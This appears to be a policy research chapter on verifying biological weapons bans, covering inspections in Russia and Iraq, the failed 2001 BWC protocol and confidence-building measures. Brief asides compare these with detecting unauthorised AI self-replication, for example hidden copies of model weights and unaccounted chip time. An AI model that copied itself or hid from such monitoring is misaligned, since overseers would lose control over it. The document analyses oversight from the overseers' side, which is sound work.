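At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams still found large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for lines that could have filled weapons. Safety containment was far more elaborate than the current work required. These features matched Pasechnik's account, and Kelly thinks the visits confirmed Soviet violations after 1975, though the teams found no "smoking gun". They learned much less about the plants' current purpose, because a former weapons plant looks much the same whether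 its weapons work has ended for good or it is being kept ready to resume production.

The visits also tested *managed access*, rules that let inspectors answer a question while the host protects unrelated secrets. Kelly judged that it failed in Russia because it depends on a cooperative host. If a host keeps a room closed and gives an unconvincing reason, inspectors leave more suspicious than when they arrived.

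Return visits caused a different problem. The Americans and British wanted to investigate a suspected violator, but the Soviet side had insisted since late 1990 on visiting their sites too. In December 1991, Soviet experts toured four American sites, saw bunkers and filling lines left over from the programme that the United States had abandoned in 1969, and declared that the Americans had a mothballed weapons capability. In February 1994, Russian experts visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut. The Indiana site had been a weapons plant in the 1940s and was now derelict. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally.

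Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised anything of commercial value, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The industry's hostility later contributed to the United States' rejection of the Convention's draft verification protocol. A visit to Evans Medical, a British company in Liverpool, went much more smoothly a month later. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, when it had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Government advisers had helped it prepare for the visit. The contrast suggests that preparation matters a good deal, but one smooth visit is weak evidence that an industry would accept hundreds.

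No visit to a Russian military site ever took place. The three governments spent 1994 arguing over the rules, including a two-day limit on visits and a requirement that both sides agree on the purpose of each one. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes. Russia's account, which came in October, fell well short of what they had expected. The talks also stalled over access to sites in other countries, such as the former Soviet republics. By then the Western governments had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered. In 2001, an editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, still treated the questions about three military sites, one of them in Yekaterinburg, as unresolved.

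### Four years without proof in Iraq

The inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created the UN Special Commission to make sure it did. The Commission's successor, UNMOVIC, wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the mandate allowed inspectors to "go anywhere at anytime and inspect anything deemed relevant". The Commission had helicopters and a U-2 surveillance aircraft, and an oil embargo put pressure on Iraq to cooperate.

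Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons. Between June and August it cleaned the sites where it had made them, removed the records and prepared cover stories. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August, Iraqi officials admitted only to military research at one site, Salman Pak, and described it as the work of ten people who had produced ten papers.

Iraq's main biological weapons factory was Al Hakam, built in the desert in 1988 without foreign contractors. Iraq told inspectors that the plant made animal feed, and the samples they took on their first visit, in September 1991, tested negative. UNMOVIC's retrospective *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) lists what struck the inspectors as odd: anti-aircraft units around the perimeter, bunker-like structures, great distances between buildings and a weak economic case for the product. But the plant lacked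 the containment that the inspectors, as experts on biological weapons, expected anyone handling dangerous microbes to have. They took this as evidence that it could not have made weapons, when in fact Iraqi scientists had accepted the risk of working without containment.

A foreign company had built a plant at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. Iraq took it over in 1990, put up several brick walls and produced about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin there in roughly ten weeks. Inspectors visited the plant between 1991 and 1995 and wrongly judged it legitimate because Iraq had not altered its original design.

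Foreign intelligence did not help much either. Governments gave the inspectors lists of suspected sites, some of them said to have underground structures, but none of the listed sites they visited had been part of the programme. Al Hakam, Al Dawrah and the third production site, Al Fudaliyah, were not on the lists. In October 1991, UN chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them to carry biological agents. Some of the bombs had black stripes, but the inspectors did not yet know what the stripes meant.

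UNMOVIC thinks that a proper sampling plan could have improved the chances of finding traces earlier. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that inspectors did eventually find anthrax bacteria in two fermenters and a storage tank at Al Dawrah. But Iraq had expected sampling and decontaminated its equipment, and it was cornered by other evidence that was harder to remove.

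### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Bacteria need growth medium, a nutrient mixture that hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections and weapons factories use in bulk. According to a digest published by FAS, the Special Commission reviewed everything it knew in autumn 1994 and tried to draw up a *material balance*, which compares what a country has acquired with what it has used and what is left. Foreign suppliers told the inspectors what they had sold to Iraq.

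The Commission reported its findings to the Security Council in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995). In 1988 alone, an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports were enough for more than 190 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

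The details made the hospital story worse. Medium spoils quickly once a package is open, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but this had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. (A summary of a former inspector's account, The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, gives 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, probably because it includes purchases from other years.)

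Iraqi officials said the purchase had been a one-off mistake. They said the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. None had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had sent the looted hospitals replacements, even though tonnes of the same material were in storage. Officials produced documents to support this account but later had to admit that they had "recreated" them.

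Iraq had also bought a dryer able to produce particles of 1 to 10 microns, a size suited to biological weapons but not to the pesticide it claimed to be making. It had given a false destination for a fermenter that went to Al Hakam. The Commission had no weapon, sample or confession, but Iraq's explanations could not all be true, and it concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of these supplies to make biological weapons.

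On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Three days later Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August, Iraqi officials withdrew the declaration and told the inspectors that Iraq had filled 166 bombs (it later said 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the totals Iraq then declared: at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer.

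UNMOVIC gives the investigation of growth medium much of the credit for Iraq's July admission, and the timing supports this, since Hussein Kamel was still in Baghdad. But sanctions also played a part. Iraqi ministers had said openly in May that they would deal with the biological question if they saw a prospect of ending the sanctions. Inspectors had found a discrepancy that Iraq had to explain, and the embargo put pressure on it to stop refusing. Iraq admitted to having made weapons only after Kamel had left and could contradict the official account.

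For AI, the nearest equivalent to the missing growth medium would be chip time that nobody can account for. The comparison offers hope only for detecting large-scale replication. Iraq's imports of medium exposed its weapons programme because they were about two hundred times what its hospitals used in a year, but a single copy of a small model would use too little chip time to stand out in a data centre's records.

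### Proving that nothing is left

In 1996, Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision and destroyed about 28 tonnes of growth medium and chemical ingredients, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). But it had already destroyed its weapons in 1991, secretly and without keeping usable records. Although the inspectors' accounting had exposed Iraq's lie, they could never establish how much weapons material it had made or whether all of it was gone. In its closing report, the Special Commission said it could not present a material balance for the biological programme (United Nations, 1999).

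Seed stocks were the hardest to verify. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for every culture that Iraqi scientists might have made from the vials they had opened. A stray copy of a model's weights is more like those cultures than like the drums of growth medium.

UNMOVIC now thinks that Iraq destroyed all its bulk biological agent in 1991, and the Iraq Survey Group came to similar conclusions. So the programme had been over for four years when inspectors exposed it, and they then spent several more years unable to confirm that it had ended. The inspectors say that "proving the negative" leads to "unending inspections".

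Monitoring may have done more good than detection. By 1995 the Commission was monitoring about 80 biological sites, with cameras at a few of them and a Baghdad-based team whose visits were mostly unannounced. Former inspectors believe this deterred Iraq from restarting its biological weapons work. The biological record alone can't confirm that, because UNMOVIC also found no sign of renewed work when inspections resumed in late 2002 after a four-year gap. The missile record is better evidence, because Iraq stopped its forbidden missile projects once monitoring was fully running and resumed them only while the inspectors were away.

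The Special Commission had spent about $100 million by the end of 1995, not counting the staff and aircraft that governments lent it. Its work depended on Iraq's defeat and on a Security Council that was united for a while. UNMOVIC says that such powers are "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections".

Some of the Special Commission's methods might have been worth borrowing even without its powers. When the Convention's members met in 1991 to review the treaty, Johan Molander, a Swedish diplomat assisting the head of the Commission, was ready to brief them on the first lessons from Iraq, but the briefing did not take place. Sims writes that the American delegation regarded Iraq as a special case, the punishment of a defeated aggressor, with no lessons for anyone else.

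## Why did the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapse?

Between 1995 and 2001, about 55 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the treaty. They had a complete 210-page draft when the United States rejected it in July 2001, and the members have agreed on nothing comparable since. People close to the talks disagreed about whether the United States had wrecked a workable agreement or left one that was already failing. If governments gave up because nobody can verify a ban on something small and dual-use, a ban on autonomous AI replication would probably run into the same problem. The collapse would be a weaker reason for pessimism about AI if it resulted from a trade dispute or a change of president.

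### From expert study to complete draft

When the members met to review the Convention in September 1991, some governments wanted to start negotiating verification measures immediately. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) says the United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify the ban. Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the later talks. As a compromise, the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study only the scientific and technical aspects of verification. VEREX held four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993 and agreed on a report by consensus (FAS, 1993).

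The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Summary Report* (1993) assessed 21 possible measures. Governments could apply some from a distance, using declarations, satellite images and searches of the scientific literature. Others required people on site to interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records or take samples. The experts thought that no single measure would be enough but that some would be useful in combination. They left open whether inspectors should visit a site only on suspicion or also to confirm that it was in order, and diplomats argued about that for the rest of the decade. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", while supporters of a protocol took them as encouragement.

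American policy changed under President Clinton. The new administration also doubted that anyone could verify the Convention, but it thought more openness about biological work could still deter violations. In September 1994, a special conference of the members therefore agreed to set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Its mandate covered measures to promote compliance, confidence-building measures, definitions of terms, and help for peaceful biology in poorer countries. Ward says Russia insisted on the definitions and the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries insisted on the help.

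The compliance measures had to be "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Reliable inspection and minimal intrusion are hard to combine, and a non-discriminatory system can't concentrate on the countries that other governments suspect.

The Ad Hoc Group first met in 1995 and worked by consensus. From 1997 it used a "rolling text", with square brackets around any wording that a delegation disputed. By the spring of 2001 the text had about 1,400 brackets (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, spent months consulting delegations in private. On 30 March he released a version without brackets, called the composite text, which proposed a compromise on every open question and was meant, he said, to make "all delegations unhappy".

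### Which sites states would have declared

Under the composite text, a new organisation with about 250 staff would have collected declarations and sent out visiting teams. An Executive Council of 51 member states would have supervised it. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* gives most of the notice periods and time limits that follow.

Each member would have had 180 days to declare any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and joining the Convention, along with its defensive programmes of the past ten years. After that, it would have declared certain facilities by 30 April every year. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes which ones. Members would have had to declare every maximum-containment laboratory, the kind built for the most dangerous germs. A laboratory one level below that counted only if it was larger than 100 square metres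 and also made vaccines or similar products, or genetically modified a germ or toxin on the agreed list. Declarations would also have covered vaccine factories, laboratories working on plant diseases and certain kinds of work with listed germs.

The rule for biodefence was more complicated because countries with large programmes wanted to reveal less. Each state would have summarised its whole programme and fully declared the laboratories doing the most sensitive research if they employed more than 15 people or used 15 person-years of work. A state with fewer than ten such laboratories could instead have declared only the largest, up to 80% of the total effort. Smaller laboratories, down to about two people, would have needed only brief entries. Rissanen reports fears that this would treat states with large and small programmes unequally.

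A state that failed to declare would gradually have lost privileges, such as access to other states' declarations, its vote or its right to sit on the Executive Council. The organisation's director-general could also have asked why a particular site was missing.

### Two days' visit, at two weeks' notice

Most visits would have been transparency visits, which were random checks on declared sites. The organisation could have made at most 120 visits of all kinds in a year, including 60 to 90 transparency visits. A state with declared sites would have received at least two transparency visits every five years and no more than seven in any year. No site would have received more than three in five years.

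The host would have had 14 days' notice of a visit. A team of no more than four people would have stayed for up to two days. The host would have operated any cameras and decided which rooms and records the team saw. If the host refused a request, the team could not have mentioned the refusal in its report. Drug and antibiotic factories that did none of the other declarable work would have been exempt at least until the first conference to review the Protocol.

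Pearson, Dando and Sims assume elsewhere that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide. Ninety random visits a year would then reach each site about once every 28 years on average.

*Clarification visits* dealt with doubts about a declaration, including suspicions that a state had left out a site. The state had 30 days to reply in writing, and a meeting would follow if the reply was unsatisfactory. The director-general could then suggest that the state invite a visit. If it didn't do so within 21 days, the Executive Council could impose a visit, by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus. The state would still get seven days' notice. A government that used all its time could delay a visit by 58 days, plus the time taken by the meeting and the Council's debate. If the complaint concerned an undeclared site, the government could choose a looser consultation process instead.

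Iraq needed about 58 days to clean its weapons sites in the summer of 1991, but someone hiding an unauthorised copy of an AI model would need only a few minutes to delete it.

### Who could start an investigation, and who could stop it

Investigations were for suspected breaches of the Convention itself. Any member could have requested one, so they were a form of challenge inspection, which one party demands because it suspects another. A *field investigation* would have examined the area where someone had apparently used biological weapons or where a suspicious disease had broken out, and a *facility investigation* a particular building.

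Western governments mostly wanted a "red light" rule, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. Many non-aligned governments preferred a "green light" rule, under which an investigation would start only if a majority approved it. Tóth used both, depending on the case.

| What the request concerned | Council vote |
|---|---|
| Use of weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
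| Use of weapons on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour |
| A suspect facility | Needs a simple majority in favour |

The stricter rule, which required a majority in favour, applied to the cases that had mattered most in practice. It would have covered an American request to investigate the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, because the outbreak was on another state's territory. Winning a majority would still have been much easier than going to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

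Once the Council had agreed to a facility investigation, the team would have had to give at least 12 hours' notice of its arrival. The host would have had to provide access within 108 hours (four and a half days) of being notified. Up to 25 investigators could have worked at the facility for up to 84 consecutive hours. A field investigation team could have had up to 30 members and worked for up to 30 days, with access to the area within 48 hours of arriving. For human disease, Rissanen gives the area as 1,000 square kilometres. The team could have doubled it only with the host's agreement.

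Managed access would have applied throughout. The host could cover equipment, limit time in a room, close off sensitive parts of a building and refuse to let a facility team take samples. It had to make every reasonable effort to answer the team's question another way, but had the final decision on what the team could see. The composite text therefore still depended on a cooperative host, the weakness Kelly had seen in Russia. However, a refusal during an investigation would at least have gone to a Council of 51 governments instead of staying between three.

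### The American case against the text

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, "even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The same day, a State Department official said an American review had found 37 problems with the draft (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

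Mahley mainly argued that the measures would not catch cheats. Thousands or even tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone could be relevant to biological weapons, and they often moved or changed. Any list of declared sites would therefore be almost arbitrary, and visitors would see only an arbitrary selection of the sites on it, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also go to countries with large biological industries, which were not the ones the United States suspected.

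The United States would probably not have accepted a protocol with tougher inspections. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley also said that visits would damage honest states. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and a full account of it could help an attacker. Even a plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment could show how the company kept costs down. A company that used its right to hide this information might look guilty, and a rival or hostile government could exploit that suspicion.

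The experience in Iraq supports much of the argument about cheats. Inspectors with far more time and power than a transparency team had failed to recognise Al Hakam as a weapons factory. Iraq could have declared it as an animal-feed plant, which was its cover story, and four visitors with two weeks' notice would have had little chance of disproving that. The composite text also would not have produced the trade figures that exposed Iraq, because it required states to report some exports of equipment, such as certain fermenters, but not exports of growth medium.

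### Was it better than nothing?

Pearson, Dando and Sims published a point-by-point reply that August, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). Their main complaint was that Mahley compared the text with perfect verification, when the real alternative was the Convention alone. Without the Protocol, governments had only intelligence estimates and press reports to rely on, and such estimates tend to assume the worst.

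Pearson and colleagues reply that the negotiators had picked out only the most relevant sites and had never tried to list everything capable of weapons work. Several governments had counted these sites in surveys. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them. The United States' complaint that the list was incomplete was odd, because it had itself argued successfully for listing fewer biodefence and production sites.

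The comparison with chemical weapons was also less clear-cut than Mahley suggested when he said that the Chemical Weapons Convention worked because every relevant plant was declared and inspected regularly. A plant that could make a listed chemical but doesn't is not declared under that treaty's rules for listed chemicals. In the broadest category, which covers ordinary organic chemical plants, inspectors planned to visit only 6 of about 5,500 sites in 2000. The system that the United States was praising therefore already included random checks on a small sample.

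Ward's reply is stronger. A chemical attack needs large amounts of agent, while a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill thousands of people. A room's worth of equipment could produce that much, and a government could keep a starter culture and grow it into a usable quantity only once it decided to attack. A small sample of inspections is more likely to catch an activity that needs a large factory for years than one that needs a room for a few days.

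Pearson and colleagues also point out that the 1994 mandate did not mention uncovering illegal activity. Its stated aim was to strengthen the Convention and improve how states carried it out. This is fair, but it concedes much of Mahley's argument. They add that a state planning to build weapons would probably not join the Protocol, because it could never be sure of escaping exposure. If so, the visits would mostly have reassured honest governments about one another, and the states that stayed out would have been as hard to inspect as before.

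Mahley's case also contains a tension. He said that a transparency visit would have "almost no chance" of finding anything useful at a guilty site but could expose secrets at an innocent one. This partly makes sense, because an honest host declares its sensitive sites and a cheat need not. It is less convincing when both sites are declared and both hosts can cover their equipment. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) drew the opposite conclusion from American anxiety over biodefence, arguing that if even these light visits threatened secrecy, a violator would also have reason to worry. The United States did have something to protect, since it was running undisclosed biodefence projects.

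### Practice visits and the drug industry

Several governments had held trial visits at home to see how much of a burden they would be. Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports on such trials, submitted between 1996 and 2000. Britain and Brazil reported on a visit to a vaccine and serum factory, and Iran reported separately on a visit to such a factory. Austria, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the Nordic countries tried visits to drug companies or other producers, and Spain and Australia tried them at biodefence laboratories. Observers from other countries attended some of the trials. According to Pearson and colleagues, the trials showed that visits under the composite text's terms carried minimal risk to commercial or military secrets.

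None of the eleven reports came from the United States, which had the most biodefence work to protect. The trials also addressed only half of the American objection. A practice visit to a willing host can show how disruptive a visit is and what information it reveals, but not whether visitors would notice weapons work that the host was trying to hide. A better test would have had one team hide a mock weapons programme and another look for it. In December 2001, the CBW Conventions Bulletin was still calling for more field trials than the "few" that had taken place.

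The American drug industry had been hostile to inspections since Russian experts toured two Pfizer sites in 1994, and by 2001 US officials were arguing on its behalf. The State Department said the Protocol would have put the industry's intellectual property at risk. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, told CNN that it would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors "start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". Staff of the new organisation would have made the visits, not inspectors sent by other governments.

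Measured by the number of visits, the burden on companies would have been small. The protocol would have allowed at most seven transparency visits a year in the whole United States, including its government laboratories, and Pearson and colleagues expected about four of them to go to industry. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections a year. A company might still object more to one foreign visitor than to a hundred domestic ones, because the domestic regulator must by law keep the company's secrets and has no competitor to pass them to.

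Less than a year earlier, in September 2000, Mahley had told a committee of Congress that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not led to the loss of any sensitive US military or commercial information, and that officials were confident they could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol was in place. In 1994, Mahley had told the special conference that the new measures should be compulsory and include visits to facilities. The reversal suggests that something other than the evidence from inspections had changed, though it doesn't prove that the later argument was wrong, since an ambassador speaks for whichever government is in office.

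### Did the United States kill a workable agreement?

The case for blaming the United States rests mainly on other countries' support for the composite text that week. On 23 and 24 July, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed it as the basis for a final decision. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the Protocol. After the US announcement, most delegations saw no point in continuing. They spent the remaining weeks on a report about their own work, but failed to agree on it because they could not decide whether to blame the United States.

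The United States had begun to disengage earlier. Rissanen describes its delegation as almost silent through the spring session, while other governments were making concessions and wondering whether Washington would honour them. Over the whole negotiation, the United States submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Pearson and colleagues use these counts to dispute Mahley's claim that American objections had been clear for years. The counts are weak evidence, though, because a government can make its objections clear in meetings without submitting a paper.

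Former officials disagreed about how much the change of president mattered. Colin Powell, President George W. Bush's secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the Protocol.

Ward thinks the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Much of the evidence concerns Russia, which was under suspicion. Russia wanted the Protocol to set quantities of each germ below which a laboratory would count as innocent. This would have undermined the general purpose criterion, the rule that purpose and quantity decide what is legal, because a weapons programme could have worked with amounts below the threshold. Russia also proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, although two defectors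 had done more than any inspector to expose the Soviet programme. At one point its delegation repeated the old story that tainted meat had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

Trade was the other obstacle. China, Iran, India and Pakistan wanted to replace the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western governments coordinate their export controls. Under their proposal, a state refused equipment could appeal to a panel of experts, whose ruling would be binding. Ward argues that a Western government would then have had to either sell to a country it suspected or reveal its intelligence to the panel. Tóth left out the panel and offered only consultations and reporting. China still wanted the Australia Group abolished, while the European Union thought even the consultations went too far.

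Rissanen's account, written before the American rejection, confirms these disputes. Tóth reported in May that the two sides were still "very far apart" on exports. According to Ward, Russia and China also wanted to drop investigations of disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Since the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, any one of these governments could have blocked the Protocol.

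But in Rissanen's account, the talks were still making progress. About forty countries had welcomed Tóth's composite text by the end of the spring session, and Iran and other doubters had begun to comment on its details. Ward places great weight on a statement of 4 May in which China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states called for a return to the rolling text. A week later, though, the session ended with applause, and the composite text was in practice its working basis. Negotiators had reached agreement on both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty through a chairman's text, after late concessions to governments that had rejected parts of it.

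The fifty favourable speeches don't prove that agreement was possible, because supporting a text as the basis for a decision is easier than accepting it. The hard bargaining positions in May don't settle the question either, because governments often don't drop their toughest demands until the last week. The United States rejected the text before anyone could find out which of those demands were bluffs. Ward's evidence suggests that failure was quite likely, but doesn't show that it was inevitable.

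### Had compromise already ruined it?

Another possibility is that by 2001 little in the draft protocol was still worth saving. The European Union regretted that the text covered only some biodefence work, that facility investigations needed a favourable vote and that teams could not take samples out of the country. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway wanted visitors to check whether declarations were accurate, but under the text, visits were meant only to increase confidence that declarations were *consistent* with what a site did.

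The United States was responsible for some of the dilution of the protocol. In February 2001, it proposed limiting field teams to looking at buildings from the outside and letting host countries refuse sampling. In July, its negotiator, Mahley, complained that other countries were trying to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. Pearson and colleagues rightly point out the contradiction.

Because the text had been diluted, it was easy to attack, and few governments were prepared to fight for it after July. But the European Union supported it despite disliking the compromises. Dilution also doesn't fit the American explanation, since Mahley said that even the strongest inspections would not have worked.

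The two sides met again at the Convention's review conference, which opened on 19 November 2001, soon after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States. President Bush had proposed national criminal laws, a code of conduct for scientists and a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. The European Union wanted to keep the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the conference that the Protocol would have given violators a "stamp of approval". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that compulsory declarations and follow-up questions would have made a false claim of compliance harder to sustain.

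Delegates were still arguing over the final declaration on the last day, 7 December. A draft published by the Acronym Institute shows the disputed passages in bold. The United States then proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference suspended its work for a year.

### Technical, commercial, military and political causes

The difficulty of detecting a hidden weapons programme was the most serious problem, and no change of government would have solved it. But it can't explain the collapse on its own, because American officials had recognised it in 1991 and still agreed to negotiate in 1994. Most other governments also knew about it, and they wanted the Protocol because it would increase openness and give them a chance to ask questions.

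Commercial fears probably mattered less than one would think from the speeches. The limits on visits, the host's control over access and the exemption for many drug factories had addressed most of these fears, and the trial visits gave companies little reason for alarm. But the fears did help turn an influential American industry against the Protocol, which would have made Senate approval harder to get.

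The military cause is harder to assess from outside. The United States had the most to hide in biodefence and had bargained hardest for exemptions there. Russia also wanted to keep inspectors away from its military sites, as it had done throughout the trilateral visits. Both governments were asking for a system that would allow close inspection of other countries but not of their own.

Political causes best explain when the protocol collapsed. The new American administration was unwilling to accept a modest agreement for the sake of having one, and the consensus rule let disputes over exports hold up the rules on inspection. A replication ban negotiated as one clause of a wider AI agreement could be held up in the same way, for example by disputes over access to advanced chips. After the protocol collapsed, verification did not explicitly return to the agenda of the convention's members until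 2022 (Malygina, 2024).

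## What has the Convention relied on instead?

When the Protocol talks collapsed in 2001, confidence-building measures (CBMs) became the Convention's main routine instrument by default. These are reports that governments send one another each year on their laboratories, biodefence work and vaccine factories, and no inspector checks them. Members had agreed on CBMs in 1986 and widened them in 1991, before the Protocol talks began. After 2001, members added annual meetings, a very small support unit and occasional voluntary visits.

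### Annual meetings on safe subjects

Governments could have carried out most of President Bush's alternatives to the Protocol through their own laws. One went further and would have required members to accept UN investigators on their territory after an alleged biological attack, according to Tucker in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*. The conference did not agree to that. Dando and Whitby quote a 2010 reflection on the talks by Donald Mahley, who had delivered the American rejection of the Protocol. Mahley admits that American agencies had criticised other countries' ideas without making the effort to develop workable alternatives.

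The suspended conference resumed in November 2002. By then the American government wanted no meetings of the members before 2006, according to Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*. Delegates had set aside two weeks but finished in four days, with less than two hours in full session. They adopted a one-page decision to meet once a year on fixed topics: national laws and the security of dangerous germs in 2003, responses to alleged attacks and disease surveillance in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005. Verification and compliance were not on the list, so no government could use the meetings to ask whether another was cheating. America's European allies, whose main goal had been a binding verification system, accepted the deal because they thought they would otherwise get nothing.

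Members still meet every year, but recent meetings have achieved little. CBW Events, a reporting service written by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that neither the 2023 nor the 2024 meeting included a substantive discussion. In December 2025 a procedural dispute reduced the meeting to formalities. CBW Events reports that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke about the dispute explicitly supported Russia's position, but under the consensus rule Russia did not need their support.

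The BWC Implementation Support Unit dates from 2006. Its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) puts the unit's staff at three, which the treaty's members agreed in 2022 to raise to four. The Protocol would have created an organisation of about 250 people. The unit prepares meetings, distributes the annual reports and helps governments that want to file one, but it has no mandate to judge whether a report is true.

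### What governments report

The original scheme covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the members added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, which are more relevant to a country that suspects another of cheating. They dropped the form on scientific contacts, Form D, in 2011 and have changed nothing important since. A government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form on a cover sheet.

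| Form | What a member reports | What the report can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with maximum containment | Work on dangerous germs in the much more numerous laboratories below that level |
| A, part 2 | Its biodefence programme, including aims, funding and sites | Work that the government does not class as biodefence |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern of disease | Anything the government has not recognised as unusual |
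| C | How it encourages scientists to publish, often with lists of papers | Unpublished research |
| E | Laws and regulations | Whether anyone enforces them |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Whatever the government still wants to hide |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people | Factories that make vaccines for animals |

The last gap, the omission of animal vaccine factories, is odd because Iraq and the Soviet Union both used veterinary sites in their weapons programmes. Russia has proposed adding these factories to the forms, along with military biological work that a state carries out abroad. Several experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, thought the proposals were politically motivated. The part about work abroad is plainly aimed at laboratories that the United States has funded in other countries. Adding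 animal vaccine factories seems right on its merits, but Russia has proposed the two changes together.

Some of the other forms have become less useful. Outbreak reports and scientific papers were hard to obtain in 1987, but anyone can now find most of them online before they would appear in an annual return. Floor space and staff numbers used to be a rough guide to what a biodefence site could do. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that modern methods let a small team do work that once needed large-scale production, so these figures are now a less reliable guide.

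### Who files, and who reads the returns

Before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed in any year. Participation had a small peak in 2016, dipped in 2017 and has risen since. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 (Shearer and colleagues count 104), the first year above a hundred, and 113 for 2024. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 members (62%) had filed for that year, the sixth record year in a row, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025).

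Many returns come late. The deadline is 15 April, but *How to submit*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that a late return is much better than none. In 2025, 16 of the 117 returns arrived after mid-August.

Members can read all the returns, but outsiders can read only those that the filing government agrees to publish. For 2023, governments published 31 of 104. Universities and campaign groups might have the time to study the returns closely, but they can't see most of them.

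Governments disagree about whether they have to file. The 1986 conference created the returns by consensus, and people have described them ever since as "politically binding", which some delegations take to mean that filing is obligatory and others that it is voluntary. The treaty text does not mention the returns, and no government loses a vote or any other privilege for failing to file.

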